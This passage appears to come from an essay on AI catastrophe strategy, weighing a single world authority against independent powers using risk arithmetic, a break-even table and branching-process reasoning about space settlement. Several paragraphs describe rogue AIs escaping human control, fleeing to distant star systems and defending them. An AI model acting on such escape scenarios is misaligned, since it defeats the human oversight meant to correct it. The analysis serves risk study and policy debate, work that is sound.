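Forming a singleton could mean accepting one large risk now to avoid many small risks later. Suppose the attempt has a 20% chance of ending in a catastrophic war or a permanent tyranny, and the singleton is perfectly safe otherwise. Suppose also that independent powers would face a 0.5% risk of a catastrophic escape every year. Over 45 years, their cumulative risk would also be about 20%, so the two choices would be about equally risky. Over a longer period, the singleton would be safer.

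This comparison treats permanent tyranny and losing control to a rogue AI as equally bad, which some people would dispute. The break-even point also changes if the singleton still has some risk of its own or the independent powers are becoming safer.

| Yearly risk with independent powers | Yearly risk with a singleton | Years until the singleton breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0 | 45 |
| 0.5% | 0.1% | 56 |
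| 0.5% | 0.4% | 222 |
| 0.5% | 0.5% or more | never |
| 0.5%, falling by 2% a year | 0 | about 110 |
| 0.5%, falling by 2% a year | 0.1% | never |
| 0.5%, falling by 3% a year | 0 | never |

A 20% risk from forming the singleton corresponds to a total hazard of about 0.223. If the yearly risks under the singleton and under independent powers are both constant, the break-even time in years is roughly 0.223 divided by the difference between them. If the independent powers' risk falls by more than about 2.2% a year, their total hazard over all time is below 0.223, so even a perfectly safe singleton would never offset the risk of forming it.

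Waiting can also be worthwhile. If 20 years of negotiation would cut the risk that forming a singleton causes a catastrophe from 20% to 10%, the world would have about an 81% chance of surviving both the wait and the attempt, slightly better than the 80% chance if it acted at once. If negotiation took 40 years, the chance would fall to about 74%.

### Beyond the authority's reach

Space settlement would make central control much slower. The nearest star to the Sun is about 4.2 light years away, so news of a rogue AI escaping there would take that long to reach Earth, and help would take at least as long to arrive. By then, a lineage that doubled every year could have grown more than 300-fold. A central authority would therefore need local enforcers able to act without waiting for orders, and if they became disloyal, it would find out years late.

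A rogue AI might escape across the same distances. According to MacAskill, minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would probably be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies, at close to the speed of light. If a rogue AI left first at close to the maximum speed, pursuers could hardly catch it on the way. They might also find it well defended when they arrived, since MacAskill thinks star systems may be much easier to defend than to attack. This would give defenders a strong reason to settle nearby systems before a rogue AI does.

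Settlement would also multiply the places to police. If it spread in all directions at a steady speed, the number of settled systems would grow roughly as the cube of time. If an escape from any system could ruin all the others, each system's yearly risk would have to fall faster than 1/t⁴ to keep the total hazard finite.

The outlook is much better if failures stay local. Ćirković argues that settling space is the strongest protection against nearly all global catastrophes, partly because people could test dangerous technologies far from civilisation. A rogue AI that took over one isolated settlement would not end human control elsewhere. If each settlement founded two others on average before it failed, the branching-process formula used earlier for rogue lineages would give humanity about an 80% chance of lasting indefinitely. This assumes settlements fail independently and a rogue AI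 can't travel from a failed settlement and conquer the rest.

Whether space settlement needs a single authority therefore depends on how easily failures spread. Bostrom noted that many singletons could exist in the universe if they were too far apart to affect one another. Goldstein and Salib imagine a civilisation with many levels of federation, in which the levels that cover more territory have weaker rules. This would suit settlements that can survive their neighbours' failures. Otherwise, even the widest federation would need strict rules about AI.
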